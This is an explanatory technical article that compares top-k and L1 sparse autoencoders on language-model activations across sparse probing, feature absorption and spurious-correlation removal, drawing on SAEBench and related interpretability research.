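# How top-k and L1 sparse autoencoders compare on probing, concept removal and steering

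## Top-k and L1 sparse autoencoders, and the tasks used to compare them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a short list of active units, or latents. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs because each raw number inside a language model tends to respond to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to read. When training goes well, a latent responds to one thing that a person can name, such as French text or words that begin with S. This only works if the list stays short, and there are two main ways to ensure that. An L1 SAE adds a penalty during training that grows with the total activity of the latents. A top-k SAE keeps the K largest latents for each token (a word or piece of a word) and sets the rest to zero.

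It is fairly settled that top-k SAEs reconstruct a model's internal state more accurately than L1 SAEs with the same number of active latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported this at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, and Anthropic's interpretability team reported a successful replication on its Transformer Circuits Thread. But reconstruction is rarely the goal in itself. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with K = 1 could reconstruct every input perfectly by assigning a latent to each, yet reveal no structure. Researchers therefore also test whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, whether switching latents off removes a concept from a classifier or a model, and whether turning latents up steers the text the model writes. It is much less clear that the advantage in reconstruction carries over to these tasks.

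### The two training rules

A language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, this vector has 768 entries. Most of the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in this literature take the residual stream as their input, which is the vector to which each layer adds its output. Researchers work on the assumption that a model represents a concept (a "feature") as a direction in this space. The model can represent far more features than the space has dimensions if their directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few features are present at once.

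An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z of latent values:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b a learned offset, and ReLU the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder turns the latents back into an approximation of the input:

x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is one latent's direction, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions, plus a constant. The SAE's width is its total number of latents, and its L0 is the average number active per token.

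Training an L1 SAE means minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent values, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the experimenter picks. The sum is a smooth substitute for the number of active latents, which gradient descent can't minimise directly because a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this kind of SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity* to extract interpretable features from a one-layer model at Anthropic.

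The top-k rule comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which tested it on image datasets. Gao and colleagues later scaled it up to GPT-4. The encoder computes its values as before, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss is ‖x − x̂‖², with no penalty, and L0 equals K by construction.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of both types, points out a drawback of top-k: a latent that drops out of the top K also stops receiving gradient and "dies". Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. To prevent this, they initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add a small auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to predict the error left by the live ones. With both measures, 7% of the latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents.

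### A worked example

Suppose an SAE has four latents whose decoder directions are orthogonal and have length 1, and a token's activation has components (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2) along them. The L1 loss is then a sum of one term per latent, (a − z)² + λz, where a is the component and z is the latent's value. Each term is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at z = 0 if that would be negative. With λ = 1, the latent values are (2.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0), each 0.5 below its component except the last, which is set to zero. A top-k SAE with K = 2 gives (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0).

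Suppose all four features are weak on a token, with components (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0). The L1 SAE activates no latents because no component exceeds 0.5, but the top-k SAE still activates two.

| Rule | Strong token | Squared error | Weak token | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input components | (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2) | | (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0) | |
| L1, λ = 1 | (2.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0) | 0.79 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.26 |
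| Top-k, K = 2 | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | 0.85 | (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0) | 0.01 |
| Top-k, K = 3 | (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0) | 0.04 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0) | 0.00 |

The example is idealised. A real SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so its directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and its encoder only approximates the best values. Both effects in the example still occur in practice.

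The first is shrinkage. The L1 penalty pulls every active latent below the value that would reconstruct the input best, and weak latents lose a larger share of their value. A latent that should be 3.0 loses a sixth, while one that should be 0.9 loses more than half. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measured shrinkage in trained SAEs and found that L1 reconstructions are systematically too small, and get smaller as λ rises. Avoiding shrinkage remains a standard reason for choosing top-k, and is the reason given in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models.

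The second effect is that a top-k SAE uses K latents on every token, whether the token carries a lot of information or almost none. In the example, it drops a component of 0.9 on the strong token and keeps one of 0.3 on the weak token. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and say that, ideally, only the average number of latents would be constrained, so the number could vary from token to token.

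### What shrinkage does to a probe, an ablation and a steering vector

A linear probe is a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, trained on a model's activations to detect a concept. Given labeled texts, such as positive and negative reviews, training finds an offset and a weight for each input so that the weighted sum plus the offset is high for one class and low for the other. A dense probe uses the whole activation vector, while a k-sparse probe uses only k chosen SAE latents and so tests whether the SAE represents the concept in a few latents.

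If an SAE halves all its latent values, the probe can double its weights and classify as before. A probe on a single latent can also adjust for the subtraction in the worked example, because any cut-off above 0.5 on the original scale has an equivalent on the shrunken one. The equivalence is not perfect, because logistic regression usually puts a mild penalty on large weights. The probe also cannot recover a component that the L1 penalty has pushed to zero, like the 0.2 above. Uniform shrinkage should generally matter little for probing but a good deal for reconstruction, because the decoder uses the latent values as they are.

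Ablation, which means setting chosen latents to zero, falls somewhere between the two. In SAEBench's classifier tests, experimenters ablate latents and then add back the SAE's original reconstruction error. Ablating the first latent of the example's L1 SAE removes 2.5 units, but the 0.5 that the SAE failed to reconstruct returns with the error, so part of the feature survives. The same ablation in the top-k SAE removes all 3.0 units. In steering, the experimenter adds a latent's direction to the activations at a chosen strength, so a sensible search over strengths should compensate for the difference.

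There is good evidence that shrinkage is not the only problem with L1 SAEs; if it were, the two types would be expected to perform equally well on probing. Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, froze the decoder and the choice of active latents for each token, and solved for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. The values went up on average in L1 SAEs, as expected from shrinkage, but showed no such bias in top-k SAEs. The correction improved both types but closed only part of the gap between them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar test on a one-layer model, freezing an L1 SAE's directions and learning a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the improvement that their own architecture achieved. The L1 penalty therefore also leads to worse directions or a worse choice of which latents to activate, and a probe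 cannot repair either by rescaling its inputs.

### Architectures built on the two rules

Several later designs try to keep the merits of one rule without its defect, and they appear in most of the comparisons.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. With K = 2 and the two tokens of the example as the batch, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the four largest of the eight values, three from the strong token and one from the weak token. The total squared error is 0.14, compared with 0.86 for plain top-k. On GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, BatchTopK reconstructed better than top-k, and some tokens activated a single latent while others activated more than 80. After training, one fixed threshold for all latents replaces the selection within the batch, so a token's latents do not depend on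 the other tokens in the batch.

The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues is closer to an L1 SAE. One part of its encoder decides which latents are active, and another estimates how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part, so it does not shrink the strengths. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold and passes values above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, it would activate the same latents as the L1 SAE in the example, but at full strength. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it with a penalty on the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient to handle the discontinuities at the thresholds. A JumpReLU SAE is therefore neither an L1 nor a top-k SAE, and results about it cannot be assumed to hold for either.

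*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced Matryoshka SAEs, which cut the list of latents at several points and train the latents before each cut to reconstruct the input without the later ones. The benchmark version selects its latents with BatchTopK, so when it beats an L1 SAE, the cause may be this nested training rather than the top-k rule.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

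The nesting is meant to counter two ways in which a concept can fail to sit in one latent. The milder is feature splitting, where a feature that occupies a single latent in a small SAE divides into two or more in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Tokens that start with L were split between one latent for lowercase l and another for capital L. A probe that reads only one latent misses half of this concept, while a probe that reads both recovers it.

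In feature absorption, a latent seems to track a general concept but fails to fire on certain cases, because a more specific latent fires instead and represents the general concept as part of its own direction. Another Gemma Scope SAE had a latent, number 6510, that detected tokens starting with S with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81. It did not fire on the token "short", but latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, did. Latent 1085's direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with "starts with S", but it was about five times as active as the main latent normally is, so it contributed roughly the same amount of the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this contribution. Ablating latent 1085 badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", and the effect vanished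 when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

The cause is sparsity itself. Every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of "starts with S". Suppose each of these two features has strength 1 and their directions are at right angles. Two separate latents reconstruct them perfectly with an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions also reconstructs them perfectly, but its activation is √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this effect with an L1 SAE on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only in the presence of another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

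Training a top-k SAE involves no sparsity penalty, but it creates much the same incentive, because using one latent instead of two frees a slot for another. Theory therefore gives no obvious reason to expect top-k SAEs to avoid absorption, and Chanin and colleagues found it in every language-model SAE they tested. Absorption matters for all the tasks. A probe on latent 6510 will miss "short", and ablating that latent to erase the first-letter concept will leave the concept intact for that word.

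### The SAEBench set of SAEs

Most direct evidence comparing L1 with top-k comes from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types: ReLU (the paper's name for L1), TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka BatchTopK, and P-annealing, which alters the sparsity penalty. The SAEs were trained on the residual stream of two models, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller research model. They have widths of about 4k, 16k and 65k latents, with target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 for each combination. Every SAE saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order, which removes many accidental differences, although a wider SAE still takes more computation for the same number of tokens. The main comparisons use Gemma because Pythia probably represents concepts such as professions and spelling too weakly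 to test.

The "ReLU" SAE in this set is not quite the one from 2023. The L1 penalty has a loophole: halve every latent value, double the length of every decoder direction, and the reconstruction stays the same while the penalty drops by half. Bricken and colleagues closed it by fixing each decoder direction at length 1. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the April edition, the team let the lengths vary and multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its direction, so the loss became

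‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. The team thought this the most important of its changes. It also raised λ gradually from zero at the start of training, and reported that fewer than 1% of latents ended up dead. Shrinkage remained on its list of things to improve.

Such details can reverse a result. In the benchmark's first release, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used the 2023 recipe and found less feature absorption in L1 SAEs than in the others. After they switched to the April 2024 recipe, the L1 SAEs had the most absorption. They suspect that the earlier figure came from a large share of dead latents. A result for L1 SAEs trained with one recipe may therefore not hold for those trained with another.

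### Why L0 has to match

In the worked example, the L1 SAE has a squared error of 0.79 on the strong token using three latents, and the top-k SAE has an error of 0.85 using two (K = 2). With three latents, the top-k SAE's error falls to 0.04. Scores on the practical tasks also change with L0, often strongly, so a comparison at unequal L0 may measure only the difference in L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each type of SAE at several sparsities and comparing the whole curves.

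The L0 of a top-k SAE is easy to control, since the experimenter sets K. An L1 SAE has only λ to adjust, and λ penalizes the sum of the latent values, not their number, so one latent at 4.0 incurs the same penalty as four at 1.0. The resulting L0 depends on the model, the layer and the length of training. With λ = 5 and otherwise identical settings, Anthropic got an L0 of about 39 on the feed-forward layer of a one-layer model, 70 on a feed-forward layer of a four-layer model, and 33 on the four-layer model's residual stream. In some cases the team trained for twice as long with half as many latents, and L0 fell by 30% although the error and the L1 sum changed by less than 1%. Experimenters therefore try several values of λ and keep the SAEs whose L0 is close to the target. The SAEBench paper warns that its penalty-trained SAEs may miss their targets, and its results do extend to an L0 of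 about 1,000, well past the highest target of 640. Gao and colleagues instead estimated the score at the L0 they wanted by interpolating between their L1 SAEs. Both methods are reasonable, but small differences between an L1 and a top-k SAE are somewhat suspect when their L0 values are only roughly equal.

### Two separate questions

Matching L0, width and data helps show which of two SAEs is better. To find out whether any SAE is worth using for the task, researchers have to compare SAEs with a method that doesn't use one.

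The comparison depends heavily on the baseline. Both Gao and colleagues and the SAEBench team find that sparse probes on SAE latents outperform probes on single entries of the residual stream. That baseline is weak, because a feature is a direction and will usually be spread over many entries. A dense linear probe can combine all the entries, and it takes little compute to train. On the first-letter task, none of the Gemma Scope SAEs had latents that matched an ordinary logistic regression probe. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines outperform SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. They keep those tasks partly because some are meant to diagnose an SAE rather than solve a practical problem.

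Unlike a probe, an SAE trains without labelled examples and may find concepts that nobody was looking for, which is a fair reason to use one for exploration. This advantage does not help much in the tasks considered here, because each begins with a known concept and the experimenter generally needs labelled examples anyway to decide which latents to read or ablate. The experimenter could train a probe on those examples directly.

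## Detecting a concept with one to five latents

Sparse probing limits a probe to one or a few latents. In OpenAI's 2024 comparison, top-k SAEs generally beat L1 SAEs on this test. In SAEBench, a year later, L1 SAEs had the highest score overall, but only with many more active latents than usual.

### The 2024 comparison on 61 datasets

Gao and colleagues collected 61 binary classification datasets, on subjects such as the sentiment of a review, the language of a text and whether a person is still alive. For each dataset they trained a separate logistic regression on every latent and kept the lowest loss they found:

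min over i, w, b of −E[ y log σ(wzᵢ + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(wzᵢ + b)) ]

Here y is the label (1 or 0), zᵢ is the value of latent i, w and b are the probe's weight and offset, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is low when the probe gives the correct label a high probability. A probe that always outputs 50% has a loss of about 0.69.

On GPT-2 small, top-k SAEs generally had a lower probing loss than L1 SAEs of similar L0, and both did much better than the weak baseline of single residual-stream entries. For GPT-4, the best single entries had an average loss of 0.600, not far below the 0.69 of a constant guess. The L1 SAEs followed the 2023 recipe, but few of their latents were dead, so dead latents probably don't explain the gap. Probing improved as K rose, then got worse. At K = 512, which is close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's activations,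 probing was poor and many latents fired on a large share of tokens.

The probe uses the encoder's values zᵢ before the top-k rule or the ReLU sets any of them to zero, so a latent that narrowly misses the top K on a token still contributes to the probe. The test therefore measures whether the encoder has learned a direction for the concept, which is a weaker requirement than having the concept appear among the active latents. Top-k's advantage here must come from better directions, since neither shrinkage nor the choice of active latents affects the probe directly.

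Gao and colleagues called the metric "quite noisy" and thought that more and better tasks would help. They also pointed out that the metric relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. The experimenter picks the concepts, and a model may have no single feature for "is a journalist" even if an SAE has found every feature the model has.

### The SAEBench procedure

Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test for SAEBench. They use 35 binary tasks from five datasets. The tasks cover the profession of a person in a short biography, the product category and sentiment of Amazon reviews, the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of code from GitHub, and the topic of news articles. Each task is to decide whether a text belongs to one class or to any of the others in a group of up to five. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut off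 at 128 tokens. For code, they drop the first 150 characters, which often contain a licence notice.

The test then has four steps:

1. Run each text through the language model and encode the activation of every token with the SAE.
2. Average each latent over the tokens of the text, leaving out padding, so that the text has one value per latent.
3. For each latent, compare its mean on the positive training texts with its mean on the negative ones, and keep the k latents with the largest difference.
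4. Train a logistic regression on those k values and measure its accuracy on the test texts.

Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with k = 1, 2 and 5, focusing on k = 1. They also tried taking each latent's maximum over the text instead of its average, which was slightly less accurate. Unlike the OpenAI test, this one uses the latents after the sparsity rule is applied, so a latent that is switched off on a token contributes zero.

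The third step takes little compute, and Wes Gurnee and colleagues had earlier found it about as good as more complex ways of choosing latents. But it can still pick the wrong one. Suppose latent A averages 2.0 on positive texts and 1.0 on negative ones, but varies so much between texts that the two groups overlap heavily. Latent B is 0.5 on every positive text and 0 on every negative one. B would classify perfectly, but A has the larger difference in means, so a probe with k = 1 uses only A. With k = 2, the probe uses both and can put its weight on B. A low score at k = 1 may therefore mean that no latent tracks the concept, or that one does but the third step didn't select it.

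### Small differences at the usual sparsity

The main comparison uses SAEs with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All of them clearly beat probes on single entries of the residual stream, which reach an accuracy of 0.65. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, is a somewhat better baseline. The SAEs' lead over PCA is substantially larger with five latents than with one. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares SAE probes with dense probes on 113 datasets.

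The SAEs' scores fall within a narrow range, and Karvonen and colleagues say the test does little to separate architectures, widths or sparsities. Sparse probing isn't among the five metrics on which they list the L1 SAE as trailing the others. So although top-k SAEs are better at reconstruction, they are not clearly better at detection, at least at the L0 values of 20 to 200 that researchers normally use.

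Other evidence also suggests that reconstruction and probing accuracy are only loosely connected. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) took existing L1, top-k and JumpReLU SAEs, including SAEBench's, replaced the activation function with a trainable one, and trained them further at the same L0. Reconstruction improved for all three types, but they claim only that probing accuracy did not fall.

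Matryoshka SAEs do best or nearly best in the usual range. The SAEBench paper ranks them first on sparse probing, while Karvonen and colleagues call them "near best" on the project's website, which suggests a small margin. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that they beat ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 tested. Both select latents with BatchTopK, so the difference must come from the nested training. Matryoshka SAEs also had the best probing scores on the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), despite poor reconstruction.

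Even this lead may shrink if each type uses its best L0. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a related probing test with SAEs of width 16k. With one latent (k = 1), BatchTopK had an accuracy of 0.767 at a target L0 of 400, and Matryoshka had 0.768 at an L0 of 200. The reported spread was 0.002 to 0.003, so the two are effectively tied. Using five latents instead of one raised the Matryoshka SAE's accuracy to 0.810, a far larger gain than any from changing the architecture.

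For plain top-k, *AbsTopK* (2025) gives SAEBench probing scores next to those of JumpReLU SAEs:

| Model and layer | Top-k | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 14 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

JumpReLU is ahead in each row, but by at most 0.02, and the top-k score changes twice as much between layers 12 and 14 of the same model. The table has no L1 SAE, but it shows how small the difference between architectures can be on this test.

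The best width also depends on the layer. In the benchmark's first release, wider SAEs were strictly worse at probing on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, while results on later layers were mixed. A ranking from layer 12 may therefore not hold at other layers.

### The L1 result at high L0

At width 65k, L1 SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best overall scores at k = 1. They beat the top-k SAEs, including those with K = 320 and K = 640, and the Matryoshka SAEs, which lose their advantage at these L0 values.

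This is decent evidence that the L1 penalty does not by itself prevent a latent from being a good detector. Shrinkage was unlikely to prevent it, because a probe can rescale its input. The worse directions of L1 SAEs were a more serious concern, but they evidently do little harm here. This evidence makes it hard to argue that top-k SAEs are generally better for detecting concepts.

L1 SAEs do better at a high L0, where SAEs are hardest for a person to interpret, so the result does not show that they are the better choice at an L0 of 20 to 200. Researchers settled on that range because earlier work found the most interpretable latents there, and SAEBench also finds that a lower L0 often makes latents easier to interpret. At an L0 of 500, hundreds of latents are active on a typical token, which makes the SAE hard to interpret even if one latent tracks French very well.

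The lead also depends on few SAEs. Only two of the benchmark's six L0 targets are above 200, and the test is so noisy that small differences are unreliable. The claim applies to k = 1 at the largest width, on one layer of one model. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M for all the metrics that use labelled concepts, including sparse probing.

A comparison in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) may explain the L1 result. It used JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs trained on a billion tokens, also at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The two types were similarly poor at sparse probing at low L0, but the JumpReLU SAEs were much better at high L0. The paper suggests that this is because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, which can stay near the right value for its feature whatever the overall L0, while BatchTopK has one cut-off for all latents. An L1 SAE has no explicit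 thresholds, but its encoder learns a separate offset for each latent, which works in a similar way. The L1 result may therefore reflect a weakness of the top-k rules at high L0 more than a strength of the L1 penalty, but this is a guess, since the experiment compared only JumpReLU with BatchTopK.

*Sparse but Wrong* also gives a reason to doubt that the usual L0 range is right for probing. It measures the average similarity between latents' directions, which was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. The similarity jumped when L0 was too low, and probing performance seemed to peak at an L0 just above that jump. An L0 of 20 or 40 may be convenient for a human reader but still too low for the SAE to learn clean directions.

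### The absorption score

The benchmark's other test of concept detection measures feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. The L1 SAE did worse on this test than every other architecture.

The test uses the first letters of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues take all tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist of English letters, with or without a leading space, and train a logistic regression probe for each letter on the model's activations. They treat the probe's direction p, scaled to length 1, as the true direction of a feature such as "starts with S". They then find the single latent that best predicts the letter, and keep adding latents to the set of main latents as long as each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps feature splitting from counting as absorption.

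For each test token that the ordinary probe classifies correctly, they add up how much the latents contribute along p. A latent with value aᵢ and direction dᵢ contributes aᵢ(dᵢ · p). Let M be the total from the main latents and A the total from other latents with a positive contribution. If M falls short of the activation's own component along p, the score is

A / (A + M)

and otherwise it is zero. The SAE's absorption score is the average over tokens.

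Suppose three tokens starting with S each have a component of 2.0 along p. On "sun", the main latent contributes 2.0, so the score is 0. On "sand", it contributes 1.2 and other latents contribute 0.6, so the score is 0.6/1.8, or 0.33. On "short", the main latent does not activate and another contributes 1.8, so the score is 1. The average is 0.44. The original metric would have missed "sand" because it counted only cases in which the main latents failed completely. Karvonen and colleagues added partial absorption after manual inspection showed that it was common in some SAEs.

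The architectures differ much more on this test than on sparse probing. *Learning Multi-Level Features* reports absorption scores of 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 40. The Matryoshka SAEs needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAEs needed three. Top-k selection clearly does not eliminate absorption, even if the L1 SAEs have more of it. Absorption increases with width for every architecture, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and decreases as L0 rises.

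The same paper tests nesting more cleanly on artificial data modelled on that of Chanin and colleagues. Both SAEs used ReLU activations, and the Matryoshka SAE had an L1 penalty added to its nested objective. The ordinary SAE again showed absorption, but the general latents kept firing in the Matryoshka SAE. Nesting can therefore prevent absorption without a top-k rule.

The L1 SAE's last place is somewhat uncertain, because a change of training recipe has already reversed its ranking once. Shrinkage may also raise its score slightly. A shrunken main latent is more likely to fall short of the full component along p, and the benchmark's published settings then count any other latent with a positive contribution, however small, as absorbing. A top-k latent at full strength would more often reach the full component and score zero. Shrinkage seems unlikely to explain a large gap, though, because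 it affects A as well as M.

### How a single latent misses cases

*Learning Multi-Level Features* follows one case of absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent still fires on most of these words but not on "Lily", which now has its own latent. Someone who looked only at the examples on which the general latent fires would reasonably conclude that it detects female words. A probe on that latent would miss every sentence in which "Lily" was the only female word. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity also has a separate Lily latent, but its general latent still fires on "Lily".

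Adding latents to the probe only partly solves this. A second latent could restore "Lily", but "Sue" also has its own latent, and other names may as well. A probe with k = 5 can't cover a category with hundreds of members this way. A dense probe doesn't have this problem because it uses the model's activation, which includes the general concept even when the SAE represents it only as part of a specific latent's direction.

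L1 SAEs can have the most absorption and also the best one-latent probes, partly because the L1 SAEs with the best probes have a high L0, where absorption is lower. The two tests also differ in how much a latent's failure to fire on some tokens affects the result. SAEBench's probing tasks average each latent over up to 128 tokens, and a French text contains dozens of French words. A "French" latent that fails to fire on a few of them still has a high average, so the probe classifies the text correctly. The first-letter test scores each token separately, so neighbouring tokens can't compensate if the main latent doesn't fire on "short".

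## Removing a spurious correlation from a classifier

A classifier picks up a spurious correlation when it relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. If every nurse in the training set is a woman and every professor is a man, the classifier can label every training example correctly by detecting gender. One possible repair is to find the SAE latents that represent gender and ablate them.

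Removing a spurious correlation is a harder test of an SAE than sparse probing. A probe needs only one latent that follows gender fairly well, but an ablation has to cover nearly all the latents that carry gender, or the classifier will keep using the rest. The ablation also damages the classifier if those latents carry profession too. The experiment that introduced the task used only L1 SAEs, but in both direct comparisons discussed here, L1 SAEs did worse than top-k SAEs.

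### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. In this method, a person inspects the latents that most influence a classifier and ablates those that look irrelevant to its task. They tested it on Pythia-70M, a research model with 70 million parameters. They used 16 L1 SAEs, one on the model's embedding (the vector it looks up for each token before any layer runs) and three on each of its first five layers. The SAEs followed the 2023 recipe and had 64 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions.

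The texts come from Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. The training set had only male professors and female nurses. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The classifier was a logistic regression on the activations of the model's second-to-last layer, averaged over the tokens of each biography.

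SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's loss on the training texts, and keep the latents with a large effect. This left 67.
2. Read the texts that activate each of these latents most strongly, and the tokens whose probability changes most when the latent is ablated. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
3. Ablate those 55 latents.
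4. Optionally, retrain the logistic regression on the same biased data with the ablations in place.

The exact effect of a latent is the change in loss when the experimenter sets it to zero. Measuring this would take a separate run of the model for every latent, so Marks and colleagues approximate it from gradients:

effect of ablating latent i ≈ −zᵢ × (average slope of the loss as zᵢ moves between its actual value and zero)

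They average the slope over ten points, sum the effects over each text's tokens, and average these sums over texts. One latent they ablated responds to female-related words in biographies of women and makes the model more likely to write "husband" or "née", while one they kept responds to "nurse" and "RN".

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
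| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents, chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. The original classifier got about three-quarters of its worst group wrong. Ablation alone removed most of the problem, and retraining after ablation made the classifier perform as well as one trained on balanced data. The retraining result is more impressive because gender still predicts every label in the retraining data, so the classifier would probably have gone back to using gender if the ablations had left much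 gender information in place.

Most of the other rows are baselines. The concept bottleneck trains a classifier on each biography's similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", so someone has to name the concepts that the classifier should use. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT on neurons, the individual entries of the model's activations, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They then used the balanced set's gender labels to choose 55 neurons, and profession accuracy rose only to 75.5%. Choosing 55 latents the same way did no better overall than when the researchers chose latents by interpreting them, and was less accurate on the worst group.

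This is good evidence that L1 latents are more useful than neurons for removing a spurious correlation from a classifier, but it can't show whether top-k latents would have been better than L1 latents.

### The automated version, SCR

SHIFT needs a person to read dozens of latents for every SAE, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, therefore automated it. SAEBench uses a version of their test under the name spurious correlation removal (SCR). Its procedure is as follows:

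1. Choose two classes and a second attribute, such as professor or nurse and male or female. Build a biased set in which the two always go together and a balanced set with every combination.
2. Train a linear classifier on the biased set.
3. Train a separate probe to detect the spurious attribute, and use it to give every latent an attribution score.
4. Ablate the N latents with the largest scores, ignoring sign, and measure the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set.

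The attribution score of a latent is

(d · p)(m₁ − m₀)

where d is the latent's direction, p is the probe's vector of weights, and m₁ and m₀ are the latent's mean values on texts with and without the attribute. Suppose d · p is 0.5 for some latent, which averages 2.0 on biographies of women and 0.4 on biographies of men. Its score is 0.5 × 1.6, or 0.8. A latent with d · p = 0.9 that is equally active on both groups scores zero, because it can't help to tell them apart.

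SAEBench averages over eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions with gender as the spurious cue, and four are pairs of Amazon product categories, such as software and electronics, with the sentiment of the review as the cue. The score for a pair is

(A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set before ablation, A_abl is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the desired concept. If these are 0.62, 0.74 and 0.92, the score is (0.74 − 0.62)/(0.92 − 0.62) = 0.40, meaning the ablation achieved 40% of the possible improvement. If the ablation instead damages the classifier's ability to predict profession and accuracy falls to 0.56, the score is −0.20. On the same scale, SHIFT's result before retraining would be 0.86, and the result for 55 neurons would be 0.44.

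Dividing by the gap makes scores comparable across pairs of classes, but it also magnifies noise when the gap is small. With a gap of 0.05, one percentage point of accuracy moves the score by 0.2. Averaging over eight pairs reduces this noise somewhat, but SCR proved unreliable in later tests.

### Which cue the classifier learns

The score also depends on how much the biased classifier initially relies on the cue. Gender and profession give the same label for half of the balanced set, the male professors and female nurses. They conflict on the other half, where each prediction can match only one of them. The two accuracies therefore can't average more than 75%. In the SHIFT experiment, accuracy was 61.9% on profession and 87.4% on gender, an average just under that limit.

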